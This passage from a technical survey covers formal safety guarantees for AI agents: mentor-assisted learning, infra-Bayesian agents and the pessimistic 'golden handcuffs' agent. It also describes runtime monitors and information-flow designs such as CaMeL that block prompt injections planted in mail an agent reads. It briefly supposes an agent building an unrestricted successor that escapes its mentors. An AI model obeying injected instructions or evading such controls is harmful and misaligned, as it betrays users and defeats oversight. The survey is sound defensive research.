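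If the agent plans about $n$ rounds ahead, its regret grows like $n^{3/4}$ and the number of moves it hands over grows like $n^{1/4}$. For $n=10{,}000$, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states but assume *local generalisation*, meaning that what the agent learns in one state is roughly right in similar states. The average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help then both shrink towards zero. But if it takes $d$ numbers to describe a state, total regret over $T$ steps can grow like $T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$. Halving the average regret bound therefore takes $2^{2d+2}$ times as many steps, or 16 times for $d=1$ and over 4 million times for $d=10$. Regret is measured against the mentor, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever do better than the mentor.

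Some assumption of this kind seems necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that without one, the agent may have to match the mentor perfectly, which is impossible even in some problems that are otherwise easy to learn.

### Knightian uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight gave his name to uncertainty for which the decision maker has no basis for assigning probabilities. A common rule for such cases is to consider a set $\mathcal M$ of probability models and choose the policy with the best expected reward $R$ under the worst of them:

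$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\mu}[R].$$

Robust Markov decision processes apply this rule to transition probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. Arm 1 of a slot machine gives 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an opponent, picks new probabilities in each round. The rule selects arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per round. The agent keeps to arm 2 even if arm 1 has given more points for a long time, because an opponent could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its probability. If the probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gets on average 0.3 fewer points per round than it would from arm 1.

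Dennis argues that even a designer who prefers to think in probabilities may have good reason to build such an agent, because a complete probability model can require an impractical amount of detail.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses and updates them as it learns. Most guarantees for such agents require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. The real world contains other agents and the agent itself, so no list of hypotheses that the agent could process will include a full description of the world. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Each of these hypotheses is a set of probability models, and the agent plans for the worst model in the set.

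Learning is harder with sets of models than with single models. For example, a bag holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins. If not, the agent learns this and bets on red or blue. Before the draw, planning to bet on blue is better, because the agent then wins with any of the 60 blue or yellow balls, whereas planning to bet on red might win with only the 30 red ones.

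Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it discards the yellow case, red has a chance of at least one third while blue might have none, so the agent would abandon the better plan and switch to red. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording, for each possible mix of balls, the agent's expected winnings from the yellow case. A mix with few blue balls has many yellow ones, so its low chance of blue is offset by a high recorded value, and the agent stays with blue.

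In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove that agents can learn from such partial hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that the left lever pays out at least 60 per cent of the time, and another is that the right lever pays out at least 90 per cent. Both may be true, and neither fully describes the machine. If both are true, an algorithm with low regret must get a payout in close to 90 per cent of rounds or more in the long run, even if the exact chances change in response to its earlier actions. However, the hypotheses have to hold in every round, so no action can spoil later rounds. When each round is an episode of many steps, a trap can ruin one episode but not the next.

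Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their regret bound is about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$ in earlier work. With ten steps, ten states, four actions and a million episodes, this is about 0.6 points per episode instead of 3.4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve similar regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies a simpler setting without states, also leaves open when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently.

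Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems without states. In their main experiment, one arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, choosing the first arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

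| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. The reported losses imply that each pull of the trapped arm has about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward would avoid the trapped arm once it put the probability of a risky world above 4 per cent, so even a mildly cautious prior would have been enough. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to choose the worse arm almost every time.

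Another test used an environment that responds to the agent's policy rather than its actions. In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains 1 dollar, and a closed box contains 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent chose correctly, but it had been told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test required no learning.

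### A pessimistic agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes the opposite approach and includes among the hypotheses every environment a computer program can simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is a large number. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Whenever its expected future reward, averaged over time, is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor acts instead. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn good strategies it would avoid on its own.

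Take any event $E$ that has never happened. One of the agent's hypotheses is that everything continues as before until $E$ happens, after which the reward is $-L$ forever. Past experience can't refute this hypothesis. If it still has probability $p$ when $E$ occurs, the expected reward is at most

$$1-(L+1)\,p.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $L=1{,}999$ this is −1, which is low enough for a mentor to take over. While the agent is acting for itself, its expected reward is above −1, so it won't choose an action that completes $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L\geq2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. The theorem covers all dangerous events that a short enough program can recognise, so the designer doesn't have to list them.

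Covering events whose descriptions are ten bits longer requires an $L$ 1,024 times as large. The limit on how often mentors may have to step in for safety grows by the same factor. The agent performs about as well as the best mentor, or better, starting from all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

The random takeovers become rare very slowly. If the agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, then after a million steps each free step has a 1 per cent chance of starting a takeover that lasts about 230 steps. Mentors are therefore in control about 70 per cent of the time. After a trillion steps, they are in control about 4 per cent of the time.

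No computer can run the agent exactly, because its list of hypotheses is too large. Ebtekar and Cohen point out other limits. The agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, so it can't achieve a kind of success that no mentor has achieved. The mentors must be safe even in situations that other policies have created. The agent might also build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

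### The specification objection

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful AI systems, because a rare failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. He doubted that machine learning could produce aligned AI unless someone could solve this problem. One approach he discussed is to train a second system to look for failures, but each new failure may be harder to find than the last. If the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, the 30th takes 34 years, and it may well occur in the real world before then.

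Verification could rule out failures that no search has found, but it needs a specification. Critics see this as a decisive objection, since nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system. Christiano proposed requiring only that the system never produce an output that a capable overseer would recognise as catastrophic. A slow but trustworthy model of the overseer could then serve as the specification for a faster system.

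This shifts the difficulty to building and justifying a model of the overseer. Verification may also have to query that model far more often than training does, and each query takes a lot of computation. The extra computation could be modest if the requirement is easy to meet by a wide margin.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Much of the criticism of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concerns the world model its verifier relies on. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed but no proof that it would land safely. He also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the initial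 state of the world.

The essay replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct even if it doesn't predict the temperature. Where probabilities are unknown, the model can use sets of them, as infra-Bayesianism does, and then it doesn't need complete initial data either. The proposal also doesn't require certainty that nothing will go wrong because, as Martinez Suñe points out, the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

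This reply works only if the model is narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. One commenter on the same essay asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, and another called the hope for useful models of this kind "risible". A model in which people may react to a message in any way is broad enough, but then any message might lead to disaster, and the verifier would have to reject them all. A narrower model would need a proven theory of what people will not do, and no such theory exists.

 

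The essay adds further protection for cases where the model is wrong. A *runtime monitor* compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. The verifier can also check one short period at a time, confirming at each stage only that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The monitor is useful even with a real guarantee, which one critic disputed, because it detects departures from the model and the proof covers only events within it. Traps are harder to handle because a monitor reacts only after something unexpected has happened, which is too late if that event is irreversible.

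Proponents also expect AI systems to make building and checking world models much cheaper. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research agency, has been funding work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to Ammann's updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In late 2025 ARIA moved effort away from one of the planned technical areas to expand its mathematical toolkit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, and says the programme will now demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has become its technical advisor.

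ARIA (2025) said in an interview that results come faster in information technology, and that an earlier American military research programme had already shown that formally verified software can be made meaningfully secure. The world model is also comparatively easy to justify for software, because an attacker may send a program any sequence of bytes and the rules by which the program processes them are known exactly. Success with software would be valuable, but it would not show whether anyone can model physical and social surroundings well enough for the more ambitious guarantees.

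## Language-model agents: what can be certified today

A language-model agent reads text, calls a software tool, and reads the result before choosing the next call. The methods for finite games and small control networks don't apply to it directly. The environment can respond with any text, so nobody can list all its possible moves. Large language models also have billions of parameters, far too many for current verifiers to bound their behaviour over long conversations. Finally, there is no formal statement of "the agent did the task well", which is the specification objection in its simplest form.

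The software around the model is much easier to certify than the model itself. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns this text into tool calls. Designers can treat the model's output as another input they don't control, and prove that the program lets only permitted calls through, whatever the output is.

Such a program is a simple kind of shield, and its guarantee still holds when developers replace the model. If the rules only forbid certain calls, the program doesn't need to look ahead, because refusing the next call is always safe.

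As an example, Maya asks an agent to summarise this week's mail about a project called Orion and to send the summary to her colleague Ana, together with a budget file. Anyone can write to Maya, so a mail may contain a *prompt injection*, which is text with instructions meant for the agent. Maya's employer sets three rules:

1. The recipient and the file must come from Maya's request, not from a mail.
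2. The recipient must have permission to read everything in the message.
3. The agent may send at most one message per request.

### Permission rules with proofs

The simplest mechanism checks every tool call against a written rule before the call takes effect. The rule may itself contain mistakes, especially if an AI system wrote it. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL). In one of its examples, a rule opens network ports 80 and 443, but only in production:

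$$(\text{prod}\land\text{port}=80)\lor(\text{prod}\land\text{port}=443).$$

An AI agent then shortens the rule to

$$\text{prod}\land\text{port}=80\lor\text{port}=443.$$

CEL applies "and" before "or", so without parentheses around the two port conditions, the new rule opens port 443 everywhere:

| Environment | Port | Original rule | Shortened rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 80 | open | open |
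| Production | 443 | open | open |
| Production | 22 | closed | closed |
| Outside production | 80 | closed | closed |
| Outside production | 443 | closed | **open** |

Tests that cover only the first four rows would miss the mistake. The verifier uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the two rules differ, and finds the last row. With the parentheses added, no such input exists, and the verifier reports that the rules are equivalent.

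The verifier can also prove that a rule has a stated property. For Maya's agent, the property might be that the answer is "no" whenever the recipient isn't on the file's access list. The verifier reports "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a function it has no model of. Users can limit how deeply it analyses nested data. To be a certificate in the strict sense, Z3's finding that no violation exists would need to come with a proof that a separate checker accepts.

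Rule 3 requires a memory of earlier calls. Cedar, another rule language, keeps no such memory, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) names as a limitation for agents whose actions must follow a certain order. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a monitor that records the history and lets rules refer to it. With $p$, $r$ and $f$ for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to a call, the monitor decides by

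$$\text{allow}\;\Leftrightarrow\;\bigvee p\;\land\;\bigwedge r\;\land\;\bigwedge\lnot f\;\land\;\text{no error}.$$

At least one permit must cover the call, and the last condition means that the monitor refuses the call when information is missing. Sankar and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the monitor's decision matches the formal meaning of the rules for every history. The guarantee also requires that the monitor receives accurate facts about accounts, files and confirmations, and that no consequential call bypasses it.

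A correct monitor can still enforce badly chosen rules. *Tether* (2026) therefore proves properties of the rules themselves for runs of any length, such as that secret data never reach the text the agent reads. A language model writes the proof by induction on the length of the run, and Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the model. Rules can also be too strict. *NOMOS* (2026) extracts rules from written company policies and found nine conditions that would have permanently blocked their tools because each referred to an argument the tool doesn't have.

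Sankar and colleagues tested their monitor with five small and medium-sized models on customer-service tasks. At least 33 forbidden calls took effect without the monitor and none did with it. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls. Task success was 72.7 per cent without the monitor. It fell to 68.9 per cent when agents learned only that a call had been refused, and to 70.9 per cent when they also learned which rule the call violated. The smaller drop could be due to chance.

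The monitor's designers also wrote a search that looks for a permitted call close to one the monitor refused. If an agent has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and tries to spend 70 more, the search can propose spending 40 instead, with a proof that the rules allow it. In replays of earlier runs, it found such a call for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by the values in a call.

On a second benchmark, the agents could read data but not change anything. This restriction cut the success rate of prompt injections in the user's own messages from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Most of this loss came from tasks that require changes. In telecom, where few tasks require them, success stayed at about 75 per cent.

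### Separating instructions from data

Rule 1 depends on where an address came from, which a check of the address alone can't reveal. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to every piece of data and updates them as the data move. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels in their system FIDES. The integrity label records whether untrusted sources contributed, and the confidentiality label can list who may read the data. Suppose Maya has three mails about Orion, with the following permitted readers:

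$$\{\text{Maya, Ana, Ben}\}\cap\{\text{Maya, Ana}\}\cap\{\text{Maya, Ana, Caro}\}=\{\text{Maya, Ana}\}.$$

A summary of all three mails may go to Ana but not to Ben. The summary is also untrusted, because at least one of the mails is.

In a basic agent, the same model reads the mails and chooses the next action. After one untrusted mail, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including the recipient's name, so rule 1 blocks every message. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using two models, an idea that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. The *privileged model* sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan as a short program. The *quarantined model* processes untrusted text but can't call tools. An ordinary program, the *interpreter*, carries out the plan, updates the labels and checks the rules before each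 tool call. Maya's request leads to this plan:

1. `mails = read_mail("Orion")`
2. `summary = quarantined_model("Summarise", mails)`
3. `send(to="Ana", text=summary, file="budget")`

The privileged model finishes the plan before any email is opened, so the recipient and the file in the third step are the same for every possible email. Only the text of the summary can vary.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee in two parts. *Control-flow integrity* means that the agent follows a plan determined only by trusted information. The second part is that every tool call satisfies the security rules $S$. With $u$ for the user's request and other trusted information, $P(u)$ for the plan and $d$ for the untrusted data, this amounts to

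$$\forall d:\;\text{calls}(u,d)\in\text{Paths}(P(u))\;\text{ and every call satisfies } S.$$

Untrusted data can still determine which path the agent takes. When Maya asks the agent to send the budget only if Ben approves it in his mail, the content of that mail determines whether the budget goes out, but it can't add a recipient.

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that confidential data don't flow directly to a forbidden destination. Someone who sees the order of the tool calls may still be able to infer something about the data. A stronger property, *non-interference*, would prevent such inferences too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads confidential data.

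FIDES also limits how much influence untrusted data can have. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, its answer carries at most one bit, and a rule can allow the agent to act on it. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so the limit gives little protection if a plan includes many such questions.

*SPA* (2026) points out that when every tool has its own security rule, the guarantee depends on all of these rules being correct and complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of agents may lack control-flow integrity even if each member has it, because one agent's output can become part of another's instructions. Their extension of CaMeL keeps instructions and data apart when agents communicate. The proof covers the design, but they acknowledge that the current interpreter doesn't track every dependency.

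With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the same tasks among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with their extension of CaMeL. One model, GPT-5.5, withstood all 949 attacks without protection, but it has no guarantee against attacks outside the benchmark.

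The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of unprotected agents. But on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed too early, for example before a search result showed that another step was necessary. Some tasks can't be planned in advance at all, such as Costa and colleagues' example of a user asking the agent to do whatever is due today on a to-do list.

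### Plans verified before they run

CaMeL checks its rules during the run, so it may refuse the last step of a plan after the earlier ones have already taken effect. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before the first tool call. Their program turns the plan into a finite-state machine, marks values that come from untrusted sources, and uses a model checker to test properties such as

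$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{send}\rightarrow\text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every run". In one of their examples, a plan asks the quarantined model to find Bob's mail address in some messages and then writes to that address. The model checker returns a run in which the recipient is untrusted, and the privileged model can use this counterexample to write a better plan.

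Maya's plan passes the check for rule 1 because Ana's name is written in it. It also satisfies rule 3, since it contains a single `send` and no loop. Rule 2 can be checked only during the run because it depends on who may read the mails. For a similar reason, Nikolaou and colleagues could check only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo rules in advance. Their method assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan but doesn't miss violations that need many repetitions.

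Checking the whole plan also lets a company require future actions, such as that every security ticket the agent opens is later resolved or passed to a specialist. A monitor that only allows or refuses the current call can't ensure this. In a test with seven rules for security work, several of them about future actions or the order of steps, the model checker rejected all seven deliberately faulty plans.

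He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, verify plans with Dafny, an automated program verifier. Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's stated conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's rules. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a flight reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. However, a language model carries out the plan and may deviate from it, so Soteria also monitors each call. The table shows results for 50 airline tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent broke no rule:

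| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4 mini | Success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same with a monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan reduced violations only slightly, and the guarantee came from the monitor. He and colleagues found no violations in their 207 tasks across three benchmarks, as expected, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks and 90 per cent of the retail tasks, compared with 56 and 47 per cent for the best alternatives. On a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents, it completed only 9 to 19 per cent, depending on the model.

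A proof about a plan is more useful if the plan is already a program. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses GPT-4o and GPT-5 to translate plans from ordinary language into a form that a model checker can read. The model checker's result applies to the translation, which may differ from the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that translating rules and plans into formal language introduces errors of meaning. He et al. needed only a few hours per benchmark to formalise the rules with a language model's help, but later found that some rules were wrong or missing.

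The same methods apply to code that an agent writes for others to run. The shortened CEL rule is a small example, and the verified proof checkers that Philipp's agents wrote are a much larger one.

### What the mail certificate covers

Suppose Maya's agent uses CaMeL's design, and the employer has verified the interpreter, the three rules and the plan. The certificate then covers every text that a mail could contain:

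| Possible harm | Excluded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The message goes to an address from a mail | Yes | The plan names Ana before the agent reads any mail |
| The agent attaches a different file | Yes | The plan also names the file |
| The summary reveals a mail that Ana may not read | Yes | The interpreter checks the permitted readers |
| The agent deletes mail or sends a second message | Yes | The plan contains no such call |
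| The summary is false or repeats a lie from a mail | No | The quarantined model may write anything |
| The agent picks the wrong Ana | No, if she may read the content | The privileged model can misunderstand the request |
| Ana forwards the budget to a competitor | No | The software doesn't control Ana |
| No message goes out | No | Refusing a call never breaks the rules |

The first four rows depend on correct access lists and on a mail tool that sends only what its description states. If the company's directory wrongly lists a competitor among the budget's readers, the certificate doesn't prevent the budget from being sent to that competitor.

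False summaries are one of the harms an agent can cause through what it writes rather than what it does. Bad medical advice is another, and an agent may not need to call any tool to give it. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks that cause harm this way still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of customer-service and travel episodes with their monitor, compared with 41.0 per cent without it.

The last row separates safe actions from success at the task, because an agent that refuses every request obeys all three of Maya's rules. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with a small model and no attacks. CaMeL and the check in advance both allowed 64 of the plans, but 22 of these didn't do what the user wanted. The two methods both blocked another 17 plans and disagreed about the remaining 16.

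Designers can add a rule that the plan must eventually call `send`, and a model checker can prove that every path through the plan does so. But the interpreter may block the call under rule 2, or the mail server may be down. The quality of the summary still has to be tested.
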